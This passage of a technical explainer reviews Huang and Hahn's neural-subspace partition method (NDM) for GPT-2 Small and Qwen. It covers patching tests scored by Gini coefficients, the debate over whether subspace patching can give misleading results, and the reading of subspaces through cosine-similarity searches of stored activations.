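
For the IOI tests, the effect is the drop in the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. For test 5, the effect is the drop in the total probability of all valid years. Each effect is an average over 1,000 inputs with varied names, nouns and sentence templates.

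### The Gini coefficient

Patching every subspace in turn gives S effects, Δ₁ to Δ_S. Huang and Hahn summarize how unequal they are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G is 0 if all effects are equal. In test 5, the layer has 13 subspaces with these effects, in percentage points of probability:

29.7, 5.4, 1.9, 1.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3

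The effects add up to 45.0, and the leading subspace accounts for about two thirds of that. The absolute differences add up to 841.2 when each pair counts twice, as in the formula. G is therefore 841.2 / (2 × 13 × 45.0), or about 0.72.

If no effect is negative, the coefficient can't reach 1. It is highest when one subspace has the entire effect Δ. That subspace then differs by Δ from each of the S − 1 others, so G = 2(S − 1)Δ / (2SΔ) = (S − 1)/S. The maximum is therefore 0.91 for 11 subspaces, 0.92 for 13 and 0.80 for 5. Huang and Hahn compared several sets of effects with their coefficients and concluded that one subspace clearly dominates above 0.6, several share the effect at about 0.5, and the effect isn't really concentrated below 0.3.

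A partition can also score well just because its subspaces differ in size, since a large subspace tends to hold more of every kind of information than a small one. When Huang and Hahn split GPT-2's unrotated coordinates into blocks, test 1 gave a coefficient of 0.33. The 128-dimensional blocks had effects of almost 0.4, and the 32-dimensional blocks had effects of less than 0.1. After they divided each effect by the dimension of its block, the results were nearly equal across blocks and the coefficient fell to 0.05.

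Dividing by dimension doesn't correct for methods that pack most of the variance into a few dimensions, as principal component analysis (PCA) does by finding orthogonal directions in order of the variance along them. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute the coefficient after dividing each effect by the variance of the subspace. The leading subspace in test 5 does well on all three measures (0.72, 0.67 and 0.78), since it has two thirds of the summed effect with 8% of the dimensions and under 4% of the variance. The subspace with the most variance, about 22% of the total, has an effect of only 0.7 points.

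### NDM's scores in GPT-2

Each cell below gives the coefficients for the raw effects, the effects per dimension and the effects per unit of variance, in that order. The SAE partition comes from clusters of sparse-autoencoder features. The PCA, random and unrotated partitions have the same block sizes as the NDM partition.

| Test | NDM | SAE feature clusters | PCA, most variance in the smallest blocks | PCA, most variance in the largest blocks | Random rotation | No rotation |
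|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.90 | 0.60, 0.44, 0.60 | 0.43, 0.42, 0.37 | 0.66, 0.56, 0.39 | 0.36, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.33, 0.05, 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.71, 0.72, 0.83 | 0.61, 0.41, 0.67 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.52 | 0.26, 0.19, 0.24 | 0.36, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.32, 0.11, 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63, 0.70, 0.38 | 0.73, 0.39, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.51 | 0.28, 0.19, 0.29 | 0.32, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.40, 0.12, 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.74, 0.31, 0.54 | 0.38, 0.22, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.10, 0.12 | 0.31, 0.04, 0.15 |
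| 5 | 0.72, 0.67, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.56, 0.61 | 0.35, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.26, 0.27 | 0.39, 0.16, 0.18 | 0.32, 0.12, 0.19 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

NDM's Gini coefficient in test 1 is close to the ceiling of 0.91. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace changed the logit difference by 3.60, and the next largest effect was 0.03. The size of the effect matters because the Gini coefficient would be the same if all effects were a hundred times smaller. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured an average logit difference of about 3.3 on similar sentences, so replacing this one subspace is probably enough to remove GPT-2's preference for the correct name.

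The results at layer 8 were weaker. In test 3, the leading subspace had an effect of 2.31, followed by 0.78 and 0.30, but the coefficient dropped to 0.38 after division by variance. This is probably because the leading subspace has a large variance, since its activations share a direction but differ greatly in norm. In test 4, the raw coefficient was 0.50, so the effect of the subject's name was spread over several subspaces. The SAE clusters did better than NDM on the raw effects in both tests. The test 4 result may be due to the heads in layers 7 and 8, which mostly transmit the subject's position, as Makelov and colleagues note. The name would then have a smaller effect, and minor disturbances from other subspaces would be more noticeable.

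NDM's average of 0.71 is somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 combinations of settings on these same five tests. The average over all 24 is 0.63. But they also tuned the SAE partition on the tests, and 22 of the 24 NDM combinations scored above its best result of 0.56, so NDM's lead is unlikely to be an effect of the selection. The number of subspaces doesn't explain the lead either, since one of the two SAE settings that scored 0.56 had 9 to 12 subspaces per layer, about as many as NDM. A new set of tests would give a fairer estimate of the lead's size.

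The tests cover only a small part of each partition, since at most five of the 47 subspaces across the four layers can be the leading subspace in a test. A high score shows only that one variable has most of its effect through one subspace, which may also carry other variables. If position and name had the same leading subspace, the coefficient would not show it.

### Context and stored knowledge in larger models

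Huang and Hahn's experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B is more informative because they tested every subspace with two different corruptions. Nobody has mapped detailed circuits for these models, so Huang and Hahn designed prompts for which two mechanisms give different answers. A prompt includes the statement "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and ends with "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the context or answer "Physics" from what it learned in training (its parametric knowledge).

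One corrupted version replaces both occurrences of "Max Planck" with the same invented name. The model has no stored facts about this name, but it can still match the two occurrences and copy "Literature". The other version replaces only the first occurrence. The model can still retrieve Planck's field, but the name at the end no longer matches the one in the false statement. If a subspace is involved only in parametric knowledge, patching it from the first version should make "Literature" more frequent, and patching it from the second should have no effect. If a subspace is involved only in copying, only the patch from the second version should have an effect.

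The names came from the 927 prize winners in RAVEL, a dataset of facts about well-known entities. Huang and Hahn kept those whose field the model predicted correctly in a single token, which left 552 for Qwen and 719 for Gemma. They used GPT-4o to invent names with the same number of tokens as the originals, so that every token had a counterpart. Since they didn't know which tokens mattered, they patched each subspace at all tokens at once. They patched after the attention part of layer 11 in Qwen (28 layers) and layer 9 in Gemma (26 layers).

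Without a patch, Qwen gave the context answer about 60% of the time. When Huang and Hahn replaced the whole activation with values from the version with two invented names, Qwen always gave the context answer. With values from the version with one invented name, it always gave the parametric answer. Replacing only one subspace of 256 dimensions, a sixth of the total, still produced the context answer every time with values from the two-name version, but left the rate of parametric answers unchanged with values from the one-name version. Another subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected only the copying of context. Gemma also had subspaces with a strong effect under one version and almost none under the other.

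In the unrotated, random and PCA partitions, the two corruptions tended to affect the same subspaces. Many blocks in Qwen's unrotated partition already had low mutual information but still didn't separate the two mechanisms well, so statistical independence between blocks isn't enough to separate functions.

Huang and Hahn say that the subspaces "mediate" the two mechanisms, not that they encode the two kinds of knowledge. A subspace could matter because it holds the name that the model uses to look up a fact, or because it records that a name has occurred twice. These are different kinds of information, so even a perfect partition might spread one mechanism over several subspaces. Some subspaces may also serve both mechanisms. In an early layer, for instance, changing the subspace for the current token would remove the known name in one corruption and break the match between names in the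 other. In a late layer, the model may already have computed an answer and stored it in one place. Huang and Hahn therefore expected the two mechanisms to separate in the middle layers and looked there.

They again tried several merging thresholds and intervals for each model and kept the best combination. The experiment shows that NDM can find subspaces with one-sided effects, but it doesn't show how often NDM would find them with settings chosen in advance.

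### How a patch can create an effect

Makelov and colleagues raised a more basic objection to subspace patching two years before NDM. A patch can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model doesn't use the patched subspace for the task. This can happen because patching combines parts of two activations into one that the model might never produce itself.

Their simplest example has two dimensions. The first coordinate differs between inputs, but no later component uses it, so they call this direction causally disconnected. The second coordinate would affect the output, but it is zero for every normal input, so they call this direction dormant. If one input has the activation (−1, 0) and another has (1, 0), patching either coordinate from the first input into the second has no effect, because the first coordinate doesn't affect the output and the second coordinate is zero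 for both inputs.

Now take the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of the two activations onto v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patched activation is

(1, 0) + (−1/√2 − 1/√2) v = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The dormant coordinate is now −1, and the output changes. A researcher would conclude that v carries the variable that distinguishes the inputs, although nothing in this plane affects the output when the model runs without intervention.

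Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that trains a direction so that patching along it has the intended effect. They looked for the subject's position in the IOI task at two places, the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream after layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values and an output of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the hidden space has no effect on anything. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference, where more than 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average:

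| Place of the patch | Trained direction | Same direction without its unread part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden values of the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that does not affect the MLP's output, and patching the entire vector slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, keeping only the part that the name-copying heads can read preserved the effect. Larger subspaces have the same problem. With 100 dimensions, the effect in the MLP fell from 62% to 17% after a similar adjustment, while the effect in the residual stream stayed at about 200%. With random weights in place of its learned ones, the MLP also had a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect therefore reflects the MLP's place in the network more than anything the MLP has learned.

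Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see these cases as a normal part of how networks represent information. Activations usually vary along some directions that the next component ignores, so an accurate description of a representation may well include such directions.

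Their main example is a small network from Makelov and colleagues with input x, hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, so it copies its input. The third hidden value carries the signal. If we patch that value from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, the output becomes 5. But if we instead patch along the diagonal between the first two values, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is also 5.

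Wu and colleagues show that the direction of the third value, (0, 0, 1), also has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Patching with only the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives an output of 1.8, so the removal test seems to reject the obviously correct direction. But the output is 1.8 only because the remainder's length is about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch the subspace it spans, which requires a vector of length 1, and the output is then 5 again. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this calculation shows the opposite. The diagonal direction also passes the test, because the network's single output depends on only one direction. This network is too simple to show whether the removal test works, whereas in GPT-2 the test gave very different results for the MLP and the residual stream.

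Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of the model's answers to the wrong name, while their own work with DAS often reaches much higher rates, such as about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one of them can matter without changing the answer on its own. They also acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer of the small network would make the diagonal direction look like the real carrier of the signal. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's hidden values with the residual stream, so their argument depends on components like MLPs being meaningful units.

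### Does the objection apply to NDM?

The best of Huang and Hahn's three reasons to trust their results is that NDM looks for independent subspaces, not for subspaces with large patching effects. In the two-dimensional example, splitting the plane along its diagonals gives two coordinates that determine each other, so their mutual information is very high. Splitting it along the original axes gives zero mutual information because one coordinate is constant, so NDM should prefer this split. Choosing among 24 settings by their patching scores does select for concentrated effects, but much less strongly than training a direction on the output.

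Low mutual information between blocks still doesn't guarantee that each variable in these tests is confined to one block. Under the merging threshold, two 32-dimensional blocks can share up to an estimated 2.56 nats and remain separate. The subject's position has only two values, so it can contribute at most one bit (0.69 nats), and it matters only in the few texts where a name recurs in this way. Two blocks could therefore each contain a complete copy of it without being merged. Patching only one of them would then produce a combination that the model never produces itself.

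Huang and Hahn also point out that they patch the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. This justifies more confidence because every update to a token passes through the stream, and Makelov and colleagues found no direction after layer 8 that all later components ignore. But the heads that matter for a given task read only part of the space. The three main heads that copy the name read 192 of 768 dimensions, so most directions are disconnected from those heads' choice of tokens. Makelov and colleagues say only that the residual stream is less prone to the problem.

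Their work also suggests a direct check for test 3. The direction they trained in the residual stream carries the same variable at the same layer and token, and it passed the removal test. If NDM's leading subspace, which has 32 dimensions, carries the subject's position, it should contain much of this direction's squared length, whereas a random subspace of that size would contain about 4%.

The remaining reason is that Huang and Hahn also inspected the subspaces by reading the inputs that produce similar activations. Inspection can show what information a subspace contains, but it does little to rule out this error. The misleading direction in the MLP also separates the two kinds of sentence, because its disconnected part varies with the subject's position. Someone who read the inputs along that direction would find a clear meaning, and patching would seem to confirm it.

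## Reading a subspace from the activations that point the same way

Patching can test a subspace only for variables that researchers already know how to change. Most of the 47 subspaces that NDM found in GPT-2 Small have no such variable, so Huang and Hahn also take one token's activation in a subspace, find other tokens whose activations there point in nearly the same direction, and check what the surrounding texts have in common.

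### Preimages and the cosine search

The two researchers had worked out the basic idea a year earlier with two colleagues in *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024), which describes the information in an activation through the inputs that produce it. Suppose that every sentence with John as its subject produces the same activation at some point in a network, and no other sentence does. A component that reads this activation then receives only the information that the subject is John, and nothing else about the sentence.

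In practice, different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation, and very small differences are hard for later components to use. Huang and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance. If f(x) is the activation for an input x, and q is the input under study (the query), the preimage of f(q) is the set of all inputs x for which

D(f(x), f(q)) ≤ ε

The researcher chooses the distance D and the threshold ε. For GPT-2 Small, the distance was 1 minus the cosine similarity and the threshold was 0.1, so the preimage contained every input with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

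There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so Huang and colleagues trained a second transformer, the decoder, to generate inputs that would produce a given activation. They then ran each generated input through the original model and measured how far the resulting activation was from the target, so a wrong guess by the decoder could not enter the preimage. They tried this on the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in the IOI circuit, and their interpretation differed from Wang and colleagues' for only three.

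Huang and Hahn replaced the decoder with a search through stored activations. This is easier to set up, but it can only return texts that are already in the collection. They ran GPT-2 Small on 2,000 texts from MiniPile and on 1,000 sentences from each of the two patching tasks, IOI and the comparison of years. This gave 1,178,970 activations for each of layers 4, 6, 8 and 9. The search has four steps:

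1. Rotate all stored activations with the layer's matrix R, cut them into blocks, and build a separate searchable index for each block.
2. Choose a token as the query and take its activation in one block.
3. Retrieve all stored activations in that block whose cosine with the query is above a threshold, usually 0.85.
4. Display the text around each retrieved token and look for what the texts share.

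A cosine of 0.85 corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees. If directions were random, this would be a very strict condition even in the smallest subspaces. In 32 dimensions, only about two random pairs in ten billion have a cosine that high, so a search through 1.2 million activations would almost certainly return only the query.

### One token in four subspaces

The main example of Huang and Hahn is the token "a" in a text about a copyrighted work "under a different licence". They searched for its activation after layer 4 in four subspaces:

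| Subspace | Dimensions | What the retrieved tokens have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | the token itself is "a" |
| 6 | 64 | the token before it is "under" |
| 7 | 32 | its position in the text is about 118 |
| 8 | 32 | the text is about licences or permission |

The same activation therefore has different neighbors in each subspace. A token that follows "under" in a medical text could match the query in subspace 6 without matching it in any of the other three.

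They then kept each subspace fixed and changed the query. In subspace 2, the neighbors of "under" and "different" were other occurrences of the same word. In subspace 6, the neighbors of "different" were tokens that follow "a", and the neighbors of "licence" were tokens that follow "different". In subspace 7, the positions read were about 117 for "under" and 119 for "different", and about 565 and 384 for two tokens from elsewhere. In subspace 8, the neighbors of "under" came from texts about software licences, and those of "different" came from texts about software development. For queries from unrelated texts, the neighbors came from technical descriptions of medical or physical processes and from online announcements that urge readers to do something.

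The reading of subspace 6 also agrees with the patching test for the previous token, where this subspace accounted for almost the entire effect. This agreement is good evidence because the two results come from different measurements. The search compares activations across ordinary texts and doesn't use the model's output.

### The subspaces of layers 4 and 9

Huang and Hahn interpreted all 11 subspaces of layer 4:

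| Subspace | Dimensions | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | current token, sometimes with the tokens just before it |
| 1 | 128 | current token, usually in more detail than in subspace 0 |
| 2 | 96 | current token, almost alone |
| 3 | 96 | last one or two tokens |
| 4 | 64 | repetition of the current token, or else the current token |
| 5 | 64 | last one or two tokens |
| 6 | 64 | previous token, with almost nothing about the current one |
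| 7 | 32 | position |
| 8 | 32 | topic or main object of the text |
| 9 | 32 | unclear |
| 10 | 32 | unclear |

Five of the subspaces (0, 1, 2, 3 and 5) contain information about the most recent tokens and take up 512 of the 768 dimensions in total. They differ only slightly. For one occurrence of "John", the neighbors in subspace 0 were various first names in texts that mention more than one person, while those in subspace 1 were all "John".

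NDM may have kept these five separate because its threshold for merging grows with the blocks' combined dimension. For two blocks of 128 dimensions, the threshold is 0.04 × 256 = 10.24, presumably in nats. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so the identity of the current token can contribute at most log 50,257 = 10.8 nats, and much less in real text, where a few tokens are very common. Two large blocks could therefore both specify the current token completely and still stay separate. A lower threshold for large blocks might have merged some of the five.

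The readings for layer 9, which has 13 subspaces, are similar in some ways and different in others:

| Reading | Dimensions in layer 4 | Dimensions in layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| recent tokens | 512 (five subspaces) | 416 (five subspaces) |
| previous token | 64 | none |
| repetition | 64 | none |
| induction output | none | 64 |
| syntactic role | none | 64 |
| position | 32 | 32 |
| topic | 32 | 64 |
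| unclear | 64 (two subspaces) | 128 (four subspaces) |

At layer 9, the subspaces for recent tokens tend to cover longer stretches of text, such as a clause. The syntactic subspace groups tokens by their role in the sentence, for example as the subject or as the start of a clause, though the groups don't always match linguists' categories. The four subspaces without a clear reading have a sixth of the dimensions but about 43% of the variance, and two of them account for nearly all of that variance.

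Induction is a way of predicting text by repetition. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head at the second "A" finds the first one and copies the "B" that followed it. The subspace read as induction had the largest effect when Huang and Hahn patched the starting year. In ordinary text, one of its preimages shared "ant", a fragment of a word, and another was a mixture of "activities" and "performance", so the subspace is not only for years, although the patching result alone might have suggested that it was. The year is one of many things an induction head may copy, and it stood out in the patching test because it was the only thing the experimenters changed.

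Huang and Hahn also read two subspaces in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where patching had affected the model's use of stored facts. They collected activations from 2,000 MiniPile texts and from 250 prompts with true statements about two Nobel laureates each. In the subspace with 256 dimensions, the first part of a name had neighbors that were also first parts of names. Once the name was complete enough to identify the person, the neighbors shared that person's field, such as economics. The other subspace contained the field of the person the model had most recently recognized, even at later tokens such as "Nobel" or the first name of the next laureate. Huang and Hahn suggest that an MLP retrieves the fact at the name and that attention heads then copy it to later tokens. They present this as a hypothesis because some preimages in the second subspace had no clear reading and they did not test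 this route by intervention.

### Coherent preimages and consistent subspaces

These readings involve two claims. A preimage is coherent if its inputs share a property that a person can name. A subspace is consistent if the properties found for different queries are all values of the same variable. For example, the preimages for "under", "a" and "different" in subspace 6 all specify the previous token.

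Consistency matters more for NDM because it lets someone read a few preimages of a subspace and predict the rest. Without it, every query needs its own interpretation, and the partition makes the model little easier to understand than a long list of separate features would. Coherence doesn't guarantee consistency, since one query could retrieve occurrences of "water" and the next legal texts, even though each preimage is clear.

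Huang and Hahn found that most preimages were interpretable and that the readings of a subspace were usually consistent, but they also report several exceptions. For example, the reading of subspace 0 in layer 4 was the current token at "for" and "a", but the whole phrase "for a while" at "while". They suggest that the subspace represents the current unit of meaning, and that GPT-2 combines the tokens of a common phrase into one unit. This is a reasonable extension of the original reading, because a word and a phrase can both be values of the same variable.

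Subspace 4 is harder to explain in this way. When a fairly uncommon token such as "water" had already occurred several times, its neighbors were other repeated tokens, not necessarily the same one. The neighbors were other occurrences of the same token if it was common or had not occurred before. Huang and Hahn suggest that the subspace may store the current token by default, and the model overwrites it when it detects a repetition. They also suggest that NDM may have put two variables into one block because the partition was not good enough.

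Comparing repeated words could distinguish these explanations. If the model overwrites the token, two repeated occurrences of "water" should be no closer to each other than to other repeated words. If the block contains both variables, they should be closer, since they match in both. The existing database is probably large enough to check this for common nouns. One could also take a text in which "water" occurs once, add earlier occurrences, and measure how far the activation moves.

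A subspace in layer 6 has a similar pattern. It had the largest patching effect in the test of the subject's position at the second "John", and Huang and Hahn show two queries for which it contains the output of an induction head. They say they picked these two on purpose, because in many other cases no induction takes place and the subspace mostly contains the current token. Many queries had too few neighbors to tell what the subspace contained.

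Even subspace 6 of layer 4 does not fit its label perfectly. For the token "under", which follows "copyrighted work", few activations had a cosine above 0.85. With the threshold at 0.7, some of the retrieved texts had "work" just before the token and others had "COPYRIGHT". Huang and Hahn conclude that the subspace contained both preceding tokens in this case.

Huang and Hahn consider such subspaces consistent but dependent on the input. This claim is hard to test because almost any set of readings can be made to fit a variable whose meaning may change with the input. Researchers could test it more easily by reading some queries, writing down a rule for what the subspace means and when that meaning switches, and then using the rule to predict the neighbors of new queries. The share of correct predictions would measure consistency. Huang and Hahn give many examples but don't report this share.

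### Why the whole space is harder to read

The same search is possible with whole activations, but it gives poorer results for two reasons. The first is that neighbors must match the query in everything at once. Suppose 2% of the tokens in the collection are "a", which gives about 24,000 activations. Only about 40 of these are at position 118, because that position occurs at most once in each of the 2,000 MiniPile texts and the sentences from the patching tasks are too short to reach it. If the previous token must also be "under", there may be none left except the query. Any texts that do match fully may just repeat the query's last few words, so we can't learn from them what the model represents separately.

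The other reason is that parts with large norms dominate the cosine. To see why, split two vectors u and v into orthogonal parts A and B. Their dot product is the sum of the dot products of the parts, so

cos(u, v) = w_A cos(u_A, v_A) + w_B cos(u_B, v_B)

where w_A = ‖u_A‖‖v_A‖ / (‖u‖‖v‖), and w_B has the same form. If u and v have equal norms in each part, the weights are simply the parts' shares of the squared norm, and they add up to 1.

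Take the vector (3, 4, 12, 0) again, this time as a query. Let B be the first two coordinates, with norm 5, and A the last two, with norm 12. The whole vector has norm 13, so the weights are 25/169 = 0.15 for B and 144/169 = 0.85 for A. Here are its cosines with three other vectors:

| Vector | Cosine in A | Cosine in B | Cosine of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 12) | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| (4, −3, 12, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |
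| (−3, −4, 12, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.70 |

At a threshold of 0.85, a search with the whole vector retrieves the second vector (its exact cosine is 0.852) and misses the first. At 0.7, it also retrieves the third, which points the opposite way in B. A reader would learn from the results what the query has in A but nothing about B.

The imbalance in GPT-2 is far greater than in this example. At layer 9, the induction subspace has about 3.6% of the variance. If we subtract the average activation and assume that every part has its average size, two tokens with identical induction outputs but no other similarity would have a cosine of about 0.04. Random vectors with 768 dimensions typically have the same cosine, so the match would not be noticeable. The two subspaces that account for most of the unclear variance would have a combined weight of 0.40.

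Huang and Hahn don't think this dominance is always misleading, because a large part of an activation may be its most important information. But an attention head usually reads only a small subspace, and the part it reads may have a small norm, so a search in the whole space could miss the information the head uses.

The same effect can occur inside a subspace. Activations in a 128-dimensional block also vary more along some directions than others, and their cosine similarity mostly reflects the high-variance directions. If the block encodes the current token in a few of those and something else in low-variance directions, every preimage will appear to be about the current token. Searching parts of the block separately, or first rescaling its directions to equal variance, would show whether it encodes anything else. Huang and colleagues named treating all dimensions equally as a limitation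 of their method.

### Thresholds

Huang and Hahn usually used a threshold of 0.85, but changed it where they thought this would help. They lowered it to 0.75 for "licence" in subspace 2 and to 0.7 for "under" in subspace 6, for a starting year of 79 at layer 9, and for the largest Qwen subspace. For positions, they also tried 0.99, which gave neighbors with almost the same position as the query.

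Readings at different thresholds can differ in detail without contradicting each other. Huang and colleagues show this with a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. They examined the output of one attention head for the problem 550 + 737, measuring distance as Euclidean distance divided by the norm of the query. Below a distance of 0.009, every problem in the preimage had a 5 as the first digit of the first number and a 7 as the first digit of the second. Somewhat farther out, the two digits could change places, and beyond that the problems had only the 5 in common.

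The same work also shows that reading only the nearest neighbors can mislead. For the problem 982 + 347, the nearest activations at the plus sign came almost entirely from problems that also began with 98, so the activation seemed to contain the first two digits. But across all problems, no two activations at the plus sign were more than 0.0184 apart, so a threshold of 0.1 would have included every input. Replacing the activation with its average had almost no effect on the model's answer. There will always be some nearest neighbors, and they will often have something in common, even if the model doesn't use the difference between them and the rest.

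Lowering the threshold until enough texts appear is close to reading a fixed number of nearest neighbors, so it carries some of this risk. A high cosine can also mean less when the activations share an offset. Suppose every activation in a subspace is the sum of the same vector of norm 3 and an individual part of norm 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts are unrelated, any two activations would have a cosine of about 0.9, and every token would be a neighbor of every other at the usual threshold. Huang and Hahn do not describe subtracting the average activation before the search.

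A better procedure would be to set the threshold for each subspace before reading the texts, for example at the similarity that only one in a thousand random pairs of activations exceeds. Reporting the number of neighbors would show how selective each search was. Showing some texts just below the threshold, as Huang and colleagues do, would also help, because a property that those texts also have does not explain where the preimage ends.

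### Readers without a blind test

Huang and Hahn interpreted the preimages by eye and knew which query and subspace each came from. People are good at finding patterns, and any two passages have many things in common. Someone who has seen ten preimages about the current token will tend to look for it in the eleventh. Others can repeat the readings with Huang and Hahn's web application, but this doesn't remove the expectation.

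For several subspaces, no human judgment is necessary. A program can count how many retrieved tokens have the same current token, previous token or approximate position as the query, and compare the result with the rate in the whole database. It should also count how many matching tokens in the database the search missed, since a reader can't see this from the retrieved texts alone. If a search for "a" retrieves 500 tokens and all of them are "a", the preimage is perfectly coherent. But if "a" occurs 24,000 times in the database, the search has missed 98% of the occurrences, so something besides the token must distinguish the 500.

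Topics and syntactic roles do need a judge. The judge could read a description of a preimage and try to pick out which of several sets of texts came from that preimage. The other sets should come from the same documents or contain the same tokens, because random texts would be too easy to reject. Researchers have run a decoy test with a language-model judge on clusters of whole activations, and the same design would work here. Language models can also write the descriptions. When Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3 the preimages from their addition model, its descriptions almost always contained the main information, though with some errors. Using a model would save work, but its descriptions would still need a blind test.

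Long-range information is the hardest to read by eye because the relevant words may be hundreds of tokens before the query. Huang and Hahn used integrated gradients to highlight the earlier tokens that contributed most to the cosine between two activations. They found this only partly effective because the scores were often concentrated on the most recent token, and they advise readers to be careful with these scores. A more direct check is to change the supposedly relevant words and see whether the activation leaves the preimage. Huang and colleagues tested their readings with such counterexamples, all of which fell outside the preimage.

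### Texts that the database does not contain

A database of 1.2 million activations is small for language. The sentences from the patching tasks make up half of the 4,000 inputs but only a few percent of the activations, because they are short. Nearly all the other activations come from 2,000 documents, in which most words are rare and most pairs of words occur once or never.

This makes a short list of neighbors hard to interpret. When few activations were close to "licence" in subspace 2, Huang and Hahn suspected that the subspace contained more than the current token. The word may also have been rare in the texts. Counting its occurrences in the database would distinguish these explanations, as would a few dozen new sentences that contain the word in different contexts.

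A trained decoder can find inputs that no collection contains. The addition task has only 810,000 possible problems, so Huang and colleagues could check whether their decoder missed any. For eight randomly chosen activations, the decoder had a reasonable chance of generating each problem in the preimage. Ordinary language has too many possible inputs for such an exhaustive check, but a decoder trained on subspace activations would still help the search.

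Searching a database also misses whatever all its texts share. Wang and colleagues had found that an attention head in layer 5 of GPT-2 affected the answer, but it seemed to contain almost no information when Huang and colleagues examined it using only IOI sentences. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may recognize the IOI pattern itself, which would be invisible when every input has that pattern. For the same reason, some of the unclear subspaces may contain something that hardly varies in MiniPile. Repeating the search with computer code, other languages or very short texts would test this.

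### Information in the norm

If the norm of an activation's component in a subspace represented the strength of a property, the cosine test would put weak and strong cases into the same preimage, and a reader might never notice the difference.

Huang and colleagues compared cosine with Euclidean distance for the attention heads of the IOI circuit and reached the same interpretations with both. With Euclidean distance divided by the query's norm, they needed a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.1, which they attribute to the larger number of dimensions in GPT-2. Most of the gap is a difference in scale, because for two vectors of equal norm, a cosine of 0.9 (a cosine distance of 0.1) corresponds to a normalized Euclidean distance of 0.45. A threshold of 0.4 also excludes activations that point in the same direction as the query but have a norm more than 40% larger or smaller. Norms therefore seem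 to have mattered little for these interpretations, but the comparison used the outputs of attention heads, not subspaces of the residual stream.

The same comparison would be easy to make for NDM's subspaces. One could search with both measures, or group the neighbors from a cosine search by norm and check whether the groups differ in a recognizable way. This would be most useful in subspace 9 of layer 4, where nearly all activations point in a similar direction and differ mainly in norm.

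## A GPT-2 subspace where activations share a direction but differ in norm

In subspace 9 of GPT-2 Small's layer 4, nearly all activations point in a similar direction. Huang and Hahn compared one activation in this 32-dimensional subspace with all the others and found that almost all the cosine similarities were high. Reading preimages hardly works here, because a search by direction can't separate one kind of text from another.

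The norm, however, ranged from 10 to 50 in the ordinary examples that Huang and Hahn show. It was almost always small for tokens in the middle of a word split into several tokens, and it was about 2,000 at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which marks the boundary between documents. Huang and Hahn could not say with confidence what in the text determines the norm, but they were more confident that the information in this direction is largely independent of the other subspaces.

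Other subspaces have a similar pattern. In subspace 10 of the same layer, many activations share a direction, but not as many as in subspace 9. Layers 8 and 9 each have one such subspace, and in layer 8 the norm is again large at EOS. The layer-8 subspace also has the largest effect in the patching test for the subject's position, so the model can still use a subspace with this pattern.

### High cosines with unequal norms

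Let u be a vector of length 1 in the shared direction. We can write each activation x in the subspace as

x = a·u + e

where a is the amount along u and e is the remainder, at right angles to u. The dot product of two activations is a₁a₂ + e₁·e₂, because u is at right angles to both remainders. If the remainders are unrelated, e₁·e₂ is close to zero. Dividing by the two norms then gives, for positive a,

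cos(x₁, x₂) ≈ 1 / √((1 + r₁²)(1 + r₂²)), where r = ‖e‖ / a

The cosine depends on the size of each remainder relative to the shared part of the same activation, not on how a₁ compares with a₂. For example, if both remainders have norm 3 and the amounts along u are 10 and 50, the values of r are 0.3 and 0.06. The cosine is then 1/√(1.09 × 1.0036) ≈ 0.96, even though the activations are √(40² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 40 apart.

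Mean-centering gives a very different result for the same pair. Suppose the average activation is 30u. Subtracting it leaves −20u + e₁ and 20u + e₂, whose dot product is −400 and whose squared norms are both 409, so the cosine is now −400/409 = −0.98. The table repeats the calculation for other pairs, with remainders of norm 3 and the average at 30u each time:

| Amounts along u | Cosine | Distance | Cosine after centering |
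|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 | 0.956 | 40 | −0.978 |
| 30 and 30 | 0.990 | 4 | 0 |
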